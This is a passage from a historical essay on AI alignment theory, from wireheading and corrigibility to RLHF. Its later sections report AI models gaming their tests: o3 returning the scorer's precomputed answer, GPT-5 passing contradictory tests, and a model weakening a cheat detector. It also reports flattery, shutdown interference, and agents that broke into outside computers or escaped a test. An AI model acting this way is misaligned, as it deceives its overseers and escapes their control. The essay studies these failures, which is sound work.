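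Hibbard worked through a small example in full. The world has three true-or-false variables that follow a regular pattern, with a 1 per cent chance of a disturbance at each step. The agent sees two of them and gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly states the third. It can also overwrite what it sees, but then it could no longer notice disturbances, and the chance of having none in 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. Overwriting would make its guesses less reliable, so it leaves its observations alone.

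Hibbard admitted that he had given examples, not a proof for a broad class of agents. In his example, the agent needs to keep watching because the world can surprise it. If the world were perfectly predictable, the agent could learn the pattern once and would then have no reason to keep watching. Hibbard also proved that, under some usual assumptions, an agent that could rewrite its own utility function would choose not to.

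The larger difficulty is connecting the utility function to the model. The designer has to write the function before the agent has learned anything, so it can only contain a description of what to look for. Hibbard suggested "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The agent then has to find matches for "John Smith" and his health in its own model. It fails if it finds nothing, and if it finds the wrong thing, it pursues that instead, which is another form of the problem of the tiny smiling faces. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short account on the website of Hibbard's university, gives little weight to errors in the model. It points out that an agent which mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer will come to harm well before wireheading becomes an issue. That is true of gross errors, but an agent could have an excellent model for getting about in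 the world and still have the wrong idea of health.

Theory since 2012 has mostly supported Hibbard's view that an agent has no reason to falsify its observations if its utility actually depends on an accurate model. But this solution replaces one problem with another, because nobody knows how to write a utility function over a learned model for anything as complicated as health. Engineers also still train most systems with rewards, and those systems often exploit flaws in the rewards.

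### Learning what to value

Value learning is meant to spare designers from having to write the right utility function themselves. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, turned it into a formula. (Daniel Dewey later worked at the Future of Humanity Institute.) According to LessWrong's *Value Learning*, he rejected ordinary reinforcement learning because a machine that maximises a reward can drift away from what its designers value. He replaced the single utility function with "a pool of possible utility functions", each with a probability that depends on the evidence:

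value of action a = Σ_h P(h | a) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h)

The first sum covers every history h that could follow the action, weighting each by its probability. The second covers every utility function U in the pool, weighting each by the probability that it is the right one, given the whole of h.

Suppose a robot gardener does not know whether its owner wants a lawn or a meadow. It can mow the grass or leave it, and it puts the chance that she wants a lawn at 70 per cent.

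| | Mow | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| Utility if she wants a lawn | 10 | 4 |
| Utility if she wants a meadow | 0 | 6 |

Mowing is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and leaving the grass is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.6, so the robot mows. But suppose it first sees her buy wildflower seed. People who want a meadow buy such seed 80 per cent of the time, and people who want a lawn buy it 20 per cent of the time. The probability that she wants a lawn falls to

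(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.37.

Mowing is now worth about 3.7 and leaving the grass about 5.3, so the robot leaves it.

The robot also has a reason to ask. If its owner answers truthfully, it will mow when she wants a lawn and leave the grass when she does not, for an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, which is 1.8 more than mowing without asking. The robot consults her without being programmed to, because asking is the best way to maximise a utility it is unsure of.

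The formula has a loophole, however. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent weighs each future by the probabilities it would give to the utility functions if that future came about. In this example, a preference for a lawn is easier to satisfy than a preference for a meadow. If the programmers told the robot to believe whatever its owner says, it can ask a leading question that always makes her say "lawn". It then expects a utility of 10, more than the 8.8 from an honest question. If the robot's rule instead treats the answer to a leading question as uninformative, its probabilities stay at 70 and 30 per cent, and mowing is worth only 7, so the robot does better to ask the honest question.

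Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when some kinds of agent have this incentive to steer their own learning, and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. This closes the loophole in theory for some agents, provided the designer has a sound rule for what counts as evidence.

Nobody has such a rule. A man who buys cigarettes may value smoking, or he may value his health and lack willpower. His behaviour fits either account, so a machine that learned only from it would have to assume something about how people fall short of their own values. Scale is also a problem. Multiplying every number in a utility function by three does not change the preferences it represents, but it can change what the robot does. If the meadow numbers were 0 and 18 instead of 0 and 6, leaving the grass would be worth 8.2 and the robot would not mow. Somebody has to decide how much a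 meadow-lover's satisfaction counts against a lawn-lover's, because evidence about the owner's preferences does not settle it.

Value learning in Dewey's sense therefore remains unsolved in 2026. Some more recent theory addresses related questions. For example, *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) studies agents that refine their own values rather than learn someone else's.

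### Why a machine cannot vouch for its successor

Yampolskiy had wanted each generation of a self-improving machine to come with a safety proof. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff published a paper on why this is hard even for a machine that reasons perfectly. Yudkowsky announced it that June in a LessWrong post, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. One reader, who had thought a year earlier that the institute was stalling, was impressed that it was "finally publishing technical research".

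An agent "tiles" if it is willing to build successors that are like itself, as LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains, in the way that one tile continues the pattern of the last. Suppose a parent machine takes an action only if it can prove the action safe, using a system of axioms and rules called T. It wants to build a more capable child that follows the same policy and also uses T. Before building the child, it has to prove that whatever the child does will be safe. It might reason as follows:

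1. The child will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore whatever the child does will be safe.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, blocks the second step, even though the parent relies on T all the time. The theorem is that, for any statement φ, if T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T can already prove φ. So the parent can trust the child's proof that an action is safe only if the parent could have proved the same thing itself. This is a problem because a parent builds a more capable child to find actions that the parent has not examined.

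The proof is short. Assume T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Logicians can construct a sentence ψ equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ".

1. Suppose that T proves ψ. Then T proves "if T proves ψ, then φ". T can also verify that it proves ψ, so it proves φ.
2. By the assumption, φ is then true.
3. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if T proves ψ, then φ". This is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
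4. By the first step, T proves φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", for instance, a consistent T cannot prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", because it would then also prove 0 = 1.

One way around the obstacle is for each generation to use a weaker system than the one before. If the child uses a system called T₁, the parent can use T₂, which is T₁ plus the assumption that everything T₁ proves is true. The parent can now take the second step, because it is trusting a weaker system than its own. A grandparent would use T₃, and so on. But somebody has to decide at the start how many generations there will be. If the first agent uses T₁₀₀₀, the method works for only 999 successors.

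Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found a technique that leaves the number of remaining generations unspecified, so that every machine in the line can use the same system. They considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved, and they called their extension to agents that reason with probabilities very crude.

Letting machines trust their successors completely would not help. Suppose a machine has to press a button once, on any day. Today's version can leave the job to tomorrow's version, which it trusts to get the button pressed, and tomorrow's version can reason in the same way. If every version does this, the button is never pressed.

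Real machines have limited memory and can only search for proofs up to some length, but this limit does not by itself remove the obstacle. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources. Critch also applied the theorem to cooperation between programs. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. By Löb's theorem, both find the proof and cooperate, rather than waiting for each other forever.

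A more basic objection is that trust rarely depends on proof. People plan around what they will do next year without proving anything about their future selves. Similarly, a parent that judged a successor 99.9 per cent likely to be safe would not need T. These small risks add up over thousands of upgrades, but proofs about the program would not remove all of them, because the axioms might describe the world wrongly.

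Later theory has not solved the problem in general. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated technical note, shows that any error an agent makes about what its future self will choose carries directly into its judgement of whether to modify itself. The agent can tile only if those errors shrink to nothing as it learns, which the result does not guarantee. Meanwhile, companies decide whether to trust a new model by testing it. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey of AI that improves itself, lists among the typical failures self-confirming loops and model collapse, in which a model trained on its own output gradually loses quality and variety. Both failures come from learning from bad evidence and are unrelated to Löb's theorem.

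### The shutdown button

People who cannot prove a machine safe will want to be able to correct it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues presented this as a formal problem in *Corrigibility*, at an AAAI workshop in Austin, Texas, in January 2015. They called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with attempts to correct it, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and ensures that any new agents it builds are corrigible too.

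To make the problem manageable, they studied one kind of correction, a button that tells the agent to shut down. They wanted a utility function that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get somebody else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey the button.
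5. Otherwise, it does its normal work.

The obvious approach is to give the agent one utility for normal work and another for shutting down when told to. Suppose normal work has a utility of 10, there is an even chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button, and interfering lowers the agent's utility by 1, whether it blocks the button or makes sure that someone presses it.

| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent a press | Cause a press |
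|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9 | 14 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The agent blocks the button if shutdown is worth 2 and tries to get itself shut down if shutdown is worth 15. An agent that wants to be shut down but cannot reach the button might deliberately do something alarming so that its programmers press it. With these numbers, the agent leaves the button alone if shutdown is worth between 8 and 12. That range narrows as interference gets easier, and a very capable agent might be able to interfere with almost no effort, so the two values would have to be practically equal.

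They would also have to stay equal. An agent that starts out indifferent and then wins a lottery can do much more valuable work than before, and acquires a reason to protect itself. Stuart Armstrong had therefore proposed "utility indifference", which adds a correction to the shutdown utility. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the correction for an action a is

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a].

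U_N is the utility of normal work, U_S is the original utility of shutting down, and E[...] is the value the agent expects given the conditions after the bar. If someone presses the button, the agent receives U_S + f(a), which on average equals what it would have expected from carrying on, so it will not give up any utility to change the chance of a press.

The agent also will not give up any utility to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software for a crane. Its normal work is worth 10 without a stop function and 9.9 with one, because of the extra effort. Suppose also that when someone presses the button, U_S is 2 if the crane halts and −100 if it keeps swinging. With the stop function, the correction is 9.9 − 2 = 7.9, so the agent expects 9.9 whether or not anyone presses the button. Without it, the correction is 10 + 100 = 110, which fully compensates the agent for the swinging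 crane, so it expects 10 either way. It therefore leaves the stop function out. A rule of thumb in LessWrong's *Utility indifference*, "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function", would have warned of this problem.

The correction also makes the agent plan as if nobody will ever press the button. Soares and colleagues imagined a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that only watches expects 5. But it could build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so an agent that assumes the button will stay unpressed expects 10 and builds the arm. It behaves as though it could prevent bad news by arranging to be shut down when the news arrives. Armstrong's version of the method avoids the problem with the crane, but it too makes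 agents act as if they had false beliefs.

They thought two other remedies were inadequate. One was to make the agent uncertain about its goal, as Yudkowsky had proposed in 2001 and Dewey in 2011. An agent told to find out what satisfies people most might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because the programmers' mistake lies in how it interprets the evidence, and it does not doubt its interpretation. The other remedy was to penalise deception. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The agent would still search for ways to mislead people, avoiding only those that met its definition of deception.

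This makes Yudkowsky's early optimism about doubt look premature, but the drug example does not show that doubt is useless. Under Dewey's formula, a robot that is unsure whether its owner wants a lawn has a good reason to let her stop the mower. Doubt helps with mistakes the agent considers possible, but the drugging machine's doubts do not include the mistake it is making.

The paper did not solve the problem, and there is still no general solution. Writing in a philosophy journal, the Oxford philosopher Elliott Thornley called the problem more one of engineering than of philosophy, but argued that decision theorists should work on it anyway. Researchers could try to train an agent to have no preference between running for a short time and running for a long time. It would compare only plans with the same running time, picking the best plan for a five-day run and the best plan for a ten-day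 run without preferring ten days to five. Under some further conditions, such an agent would ignore the chance that somebody will shut it down, unlike the paperclip agent that removes its switch. Proposals of this kind satisfy some of the five conditions, or all of them under assumptions that nobody has shown to hold for a real system. The fourth condition, about building other agents, has been especially hard to meet.

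### The agenda of 2014

At the end of 2014, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein organized these problems into three questions in a report for MIRI, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify goals that are good for people, and how to make sure the agent helps its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes. Most of the report is about the first question. The second covers Dewey's problem, and the third is corrigibility.

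Soares and Fallenstein used the history of chess to argue for studying ideal agents. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly if it had unlimited computing power. No computer could run it, but from then on people knew what they were trying to approximate, and in 1997 a computer beat the world champion. Soares and Fallenstein thought that nobody had yet given a comparable description of an agent that acts safely in the real world. AIXI came closest, but it fell short in several ways even with unlimited computing power.

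One problem with AIXI is that it is defined as separate from the world it models. It sends actions to that world and receives observations back. It considers only computable programs as models of the world, and AIXI itself is not computable, so none of those programs contains it. It therefore cannot properly represent its own hardware as part of the world, and might drop an anvil on it while exploring. Ring and Orseau's mortal agents were an early attempt to address this. Researchers have since described ideal agents that can reason about worlds containing others like themselves, but these cannot run on real computers either, and there is no accepted theory of how a limited machine should model a world larger than itself.

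Progress was greatest on logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes that an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs, so it cannot guide an agent that has not had time to calculate the billionth digit of pi. Such an agent should assign a probability of one in ten to the digit being 7, even though the digit is already fixed. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. An agent using it also comes to trust its own future beliefs, which avoids part of the difficulty with Löb's theorem by using probability instead of proof. The method solves the problem in principle but is far too slow for practical use.

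Soares and Fallenstein called the self-trust problem "Vingean reflection", after Vinge, who had pointed out that nobody can predict exactly what a more intelligent character will do. Their remaining problem was how an agent should work out what would happen if it took an action that it will not in fact take. Suppose that a machine can take either $5 or $10 and decides by looking for proofs about itself. If it first proves that it will take the $5, it can also prove "if I take the $10, I will get nothing", because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. The machine concludes that $5 is better than nothing and takes it, which makes the original proof correct even though taking the $10 would have been better. Theorists have found ways to block this particular mistake, but as of 2026 they have not agreed on a general account of what such an "if" should mean.

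## From friendly AI to the alignment of trained models, 2015 to 2026

At the end of 2014, most technical work on the control problem still concerned ideal agents that no computer could run. Within two years, researchers who trained neural networks had begun to turn part of the agenda into experiments. Burden dates this shift to just after *Superintelligence*. He credits the attention the book received and the success of deep learning, the training of large neural networks with many layers, which gave researchers a better idea of what advanced AI might look like.

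### The Puerto Rico meeting and the open letter

Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others had founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. Its first conference ran from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan, without journalists. The organising committee included Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009, and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind. The programme, in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), includes a session on the intelligence explosion with the questions "Containment problem?" and "Is 'friendly AI' possible?" Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke, and Vinge and Yudkowsky sat on the session's panel.

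Nobody from the Singularity Institute had been on the AAAI panel. Six years later, the caption of the conference photograph lists Hibbard, Armstrong, Dewey, Soares and Hanson, but not Yampolskiy. It also lists Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI that December, and Paul Christiano, who soon worked there.

On 12 January the institute published an open letter calling for research on how to gain the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. More than 150 people had signed, including Stephen Hawking, Musk and the founders of DeepMind. Tegmark had looked for wording that people could sign whether or not they feared superintelligence. Oren Etzioni, a member of the AAAI panel, signed although he thought one-sided coverage of the risks was harming the field's reputation.

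Tegmark, Dewey and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, wrote a twelve-page document of research priorities to go with the letter. They divided the technical work into verification, validity, security and control. For the delivery robot, verification means checking that it takes the route with the highest expected utility. Validity means checking that its utility function doesn't leave out anything important, such as the vegetable garden. Security means protecting the robot from attackers, and control means being able to fix it if the engineers got something wrong anyway.

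### The grants

Musk responded to the letter by giving the institute $10 million, of which it planned to award about $6 million in a first round. Nearly 300 teams applied. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Musk's money could not cover all the good proposals, so Open Philanthropy, a funder that had grown out of GiveWell, added $1,186,000. On 1 July, the institute announced 37 awards worth about $7 million, in a statement reprinted in Kumar's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015). It kept the remaining $4 million for whatever looked most promising later. By comparison, MIRI had spent about $4.6 million in the previous five years.

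The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists grants to many of the early writers and some of their opponents. Bostrom was to receive $1.5 million for a research centre on AI strategy. Wallach, the machine ethicist, was to receive $180,000 for work on the control of autonomous machines, and Salamon $111,757 to teach rationality skills to AI researchers. Fallenstein's project at MIRI received $250,000 over three years. Sotala received $20,000, which he said was the smallest grant. Yampolskiy later thanked Musk and the institute for funding part of his work.

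Three of the grants went to value learning. Russell led one of the projects. Owain Evans wanted to infer people's preferences from their behavior while allowing for procrastination and impulse, as when a man buys cigarettes despite wanting to quit. Christiano proposed that a system should do what its human operator would have told it to do, without asking every time.

Open Philanthropy also reported that the institute had advised finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and that some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. It thought this might be one reason why deep learning, the technology that soon mattered most, was under-represented among the winners of this first formal grant competition in AI safety. The group of people involved was still small. Dewey, who helped to run the competition, was a friend and former colleague of one of the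 analysts who decided on Open Philanthropy's contribution. Dario Amodei, a machine learning researcher, had helped Open Philanthropy to assess the applications.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

A year later Amodei wrote the paper that did most to bring the subject into machine learning. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They set superintelligence aside as unnecessary to the argument and likely to encourage speculation. Their subject was accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems:

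1. Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
2. Reward hacking: the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes.
3. Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and nobody has time to check every item.
4. Safe exploration: the robot tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
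5. Distributional shift: the robot learned to clean factories, and it uses the same harsh chemicals in an office.

The vase raises the same problem as the vegetable garden. A designer can subtract points for breaking it, but a building contains too many breakable things to list. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered a general penalty for changing the environment, and showed why it is hard to define. If the penalty depends on how much the room differs from its starting state, the robot will also resist changes that people make, and might put away a cup that somebody has just taken out. Engineers could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but that is a poor baseline when the robot is carrying a heavy box, because it would drop the box if it suddenly did nothing.

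"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considered penalising a robot's influence, using empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how many distinguishable futures an agent can choose between. But an agent that can only press or not press one button has one bit of empowerment, even if the button cuts off power to a million homes. The penalty could also backfire, since a robot can reduce its future influence over a vase by smashing it now.

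"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described reward hacking as a generalisation of wireheading. Ring and Orseau's delusion box covers an agent that falsifies its observations, but a robot can also cheat without touching its sensors. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. If its designers reward it for using bleach, because clean offices usually need a lot of bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. The bleach case is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. The paper's possible remedies included tripwires, which are deliberate weaknesses that an honest agent would leave alone, though a sufficiently capable agent might recognise them.

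The paper's main contribution was to suggest experiments on each problem that a student could start at once. Amodei and colleagues suggested, for example, building delusion boxes into realistic simulations. They described MIRI's work as more philosophical than theirs and said it had paid little attention to modern machine learning. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a guide Yampolskiy wrote with a colleague, calls the paper a landmark and repeats its five problems, but still defines AI safety in terms of the long-term risks of AGI.

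None of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" concerns a machine that proves its successor safe or tries to preserve itself, and the paper mentions shutdown only in passing. The problems also don't address whose values a robot should serve, because people agree on what it should do in examples such as cleaning a room without knocking over a vase.

### Learning from human preferences

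Dewey's formula for value learning told an agent to weigh a pool of possible utility functions by the evidence, but nobody had a practical way to fill the pool. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found a way to train a neural network on human judgements instead. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers wrote the paper together. Their method repeats three steps:

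1. An agent acts in a simulated world and tries to maximise a predicted reward.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better.
3. A second network, the reward model, adjusts its predictions to fit the person's choices.

The reward model gives each clip a total predicted reward, R₁ or R₂, and estimates the chance that the person will prefer the first clip as

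e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

If the totals are 2 and 1, the chance that the person chooses the first clip is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73 per cent. Because people make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, Christiano and colleagues assumed that one choice in ten was random, which lowers the estimate to about 71 per cent. If the person chooses the second clip, training raises R₂ relative to R₁.

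"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) tested a way to train agents using people's comparisons of short clips of their behavior. Most of the test tasks had a true score, which was hidden from the agent. On simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true score. Agents trained on 1,400 comparisons that a program generated from the true score did slightly better than those trained on the score itself. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, and with human feedback the agent never got past the first level of Q*bert. The method was most useful for tasks that had no score. For example, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make.

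Human judgement had become cheap, because people judged less than 1 per cent of what the agent did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

Under Dewey's method, the robot gardener asks its owner about the lawn because it is unsure what she wants and expects the answer to help. The agent of 2017 has no such doubt and maximises the reward it receives. The engineers decide when to ask, by looking for clips on which several reward models disagree. In 2001 Yudkowsky had wanted the machine to have its own motive for consulting people, but in the new method consultation is a step in the training procedure.

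The method's design is closer to Hibbard's 2001 plan, in which one system learns to recognise human happiness and its output then rewards a more powerful one. It has the same weakness, which is that an agent can exploit a reward model that has learned only part of the goal. When Christiano and colleagues stopped collecting comparisons early in training, an agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and rallied endlessly. Collecting fresh comparisons during training largely fixed this. Hibbard had given a similar answer to Yudkowsky's objection about tiny smiling faces, saying that a learner can keep receiving corrections.

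OpenAI applied the method to language models. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used the same approach to train ChatGPT, released later that year.

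More optimisation does not always help. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had a model write many answers and kept the one that a reward model liked best. They measured true quality with a larger reward model that stood in for people. The gain in true quality followed

d × (α − βd),

where d measures how far the selection has moved from the model's usual answers, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, true quality rises until d reaches 5, where the gain is 2.5. It then falls, and at d = 10 the whole gain has gone, although the reward model's own score is still rising.

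### What survived in 2018

By 2018 there were so many research agendas that Everitt, Lea and Hutter mapped them in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). They found seven groups of problems that appeared in several agendas: value specification, reliability, corrigibility, security, safe learning, intelligibility and the consequences for society. Bostrom or MIRI had written about most of these, though safe learning came mainly from machine learning. Intelligibility, which means understanding how a system reaches its decisions, became a large field of its own.

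Research agendas differed in how closely they were connected with superintelligence. Everitt and colleagues placed MIRI at the mathematical end of the range and thought that OpenAI and DeepMind had turned "lofty" problems into concrete ones. In an agenda from Berkeley, the link to AGI had "all but vanished". Confinement had also partly changed direction, since the Berkeley agenda used a sandbox to protect the AI from outside attackers, whereas Yampolskiy had wanted to protect the outside world from the AI.

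Theorists had made progress on some of the old questions. Everitt and others had proved that an agent will keep its utility function if it judges future plans by its present utility function, can foresee how changing itself would affect its behaviour, and has a utility function that does not favour such changes. Many ordinary reinforcement learners fail one of the first two conditions, so Omohundro's argument that agents will preserve their goals does not apply to them directly.

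Another new argument for corrigibility relied on a robot's uncertainty about whether its plan would benefit its owner. Suppose the robot thinks the plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Carrying it out is worth 2 on average. If the robot first lets her switch it off, and she does so only when the plan is bad, the expected value rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone. But if she makes the wrong choice with probability e, letting her decide is worth 6 − 10e. This falls below 2 once e exceeds 0.4, and the robot then does better to ignore her. Researchers disagreed about whether this was a fault. A robot car should perhaps ignore a toddler who presses the switch, but a machine that wrongly thinks its owner makes too many mistakes would ignore her too.

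### Reward hacking in trained models

Everitt and colleagues cited a boat in a racing game that went round in circles, crashing into obstacles, because it scored more points that way than by finishing the race. Since 2025 researchers have found the same behaviour in models that people use for work.

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR examined runs of OpenAI's model o3 on programming and research tasks. On a set of AI research tasks, o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs, or 30.4 per cent. On a broader set of software tasks, it cheated in 8 of 1,087, or 0.7 per cent. METR suggested that the rates differed partly because o3 could see the scoring program in the research tasks. In one case, o3 was supposed to write a faster program but instead found and returned the answer that the scoring program had already computed.

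Cheating is hard to count when a researcher has to judge each run. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this difficulty in *ImpossibleBench* by altering the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. No program that follows the instructions can pass, so every pass counts as cheating. On one version of the benchmark, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time. Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating in some settings. The rate is weak evidence of how often models cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists, but it shows that a model may cheat when it cannot pass honestly.

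*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also behaved worse in unrelated situations. The researchers gave the model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks that they knew to be vulnerable. When they asked it to help write a program for detecting cheats, it tried to weaken the program in 12 per cent of runs. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable did not stop the cheating, but it reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent. Because the researchers supplied the methods and chose the tasks, the experiment tested the effects of learning to cheat, not how often cheating arises by itself.

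Human approval can also be a poor measure. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal limiting flattery. People may approve of answers that are bad for them, which is a mild form of the problem with Hibbard's happiness machines.

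The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are another example, since METR found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test was scored. Ring and Orseau's agent sought a perfect reward using a box it had been given, whereas these agents searched other people's computers for the scoring system.

| Early problem | Later names | State in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Value specification | Value learning, reward modelling | Human judgements can train useful assistants, but OpenAI's 2025 update rewarded flattery |
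| Wireheading | Reward hacking, reward tampering | Common in some settings: METR found cheating in 30.4 per cent of o3's runs on research tasks in 2025 |
| Corrigibility | Safe interruptibility, shutdown resistance | No general solution: Schlatter and colleagues found in 2025 that some models interfered with a shutdown, though clearer instructions helped |
| Self-trust | Vingean reflection, self-modification | Developers rely on tests instead of proofs, and the 2026 survey of self-improving AI lists self-confirming loops as a typical failure |
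| Confinement | Sandboxing, AI control | In regular use for tests and training, but METR's report of August 2026 describes agents that got out of a test |

### Inheritance or rediscovery

There is good evidence that machine learning inherited the early agenda's problems under new names, as the table suggests. Amodei and colleagues cited Ring and Orseau, Dewey, Bostrom and several MIRI papers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* cites *Superintelligence* as a source for the concern about misalignment. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), DeepMind's plan for extending the method, cites Dewey's *Learning What to Value*. People moved too, including Orseau, who went to DeepMind and published there with Armstrong on agents that do not learn to prevent interruptions.

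The methods have a different history. Christiano and colleagues took their formula from a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparisons, and compared it to the Elo ratings of chess players. They built on earlier work in which people trained programs by rating their behavior, and none of that work depended on fears about superintelligence. They did not cite Hibbard, although his design was much like theirs.

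Machine learning researchers would surely have discovered reward hacking without the early writers, because it spoils experiments. Amodei and colleagues mention an evolved circuit that was supposed to keep time but instead became a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. Corrigibility, however, would probably not have been studied until a model did something alarming, because no system in 2015 resisted being switched off and engineers had no practical reason to study the question. The early writers' clearest contribution was to name such problems about ten years before anybody could observe them, and they contributed much less to the techniques that developers now use.

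The shift to trained models also meant losing the stable goals, understood by its designers, that friendly AI was supposed to have. A developer today trains a network, examines its behaviour and trains it again, but cannot read its goals. Burden describes two ways this can fail. In outer misalignment, training rewards the wrong behaviour, as when a programming test rewards cheating. In inner misalignment, training rewards the right behaviour, but the system learns some other goal that happens to produce the same behaviour during training.

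### Did language models refute the early fears?

In *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett, later a co-author of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argued that current language models should change people's minds about how hard alignment is, because one important part of the problem had turned out to be easier than expected. People at MIRI had thought it would be very hard to write a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones as well as a person can. GPT-4 comes close to being such a function. Its verdict on a described outcome will usually match that of a sensible person, and a current model asked how to make everyone happy will not suggest killing the unhappy. Developers can read these verdicts and use them to train or supervise other systems. Barnett did not claim that the rest of the problem was solved, or that MIRI had expected a superintelligence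 to be unable to understand people.

Yudkowsky and Bensinger replied that the main difficulty had always been getting a superintelligence to act on human values, not getting it to understand them. They thought it would naturally learn what people value, just as it would learn chemistry. Bensinger had made this argument in a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*.

The record supports them on Bostrom, who accepted in 2014 that a machine might know perfectly well what its programmers had meant, but it supports them less well on the early literature as a whole. Yampolskiy's Singularity Paradox was about machines without common sense, and Yudkowsky himself had written about a golem that misunderstands an order, so readers who thought the danger was a literal-minded machine had some basis for it in the early literature.

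Barnett's argument is strongest on timing. Danaher had warned that a machine might not understand human values until it could already resist changes to its goals. Language models understood a great deal about human values years before they could resist anyone effectively. Developers can therefore use that understanding while they are still in charge, which few people expected in 2014.

But a good judge of outcomes is not automatically a good target for training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curve shows that a model's score from a judge can keep rising while its actual performance gets worse. A judge that agrees with people about ordinary outcomes may be wrong about the strange ones that a powerful optimiser would find. Yudkowsky made this objection to Hibbard years earlier. With better language models, it takes stronger optimisation to cause the failure, but they do not prevent it.

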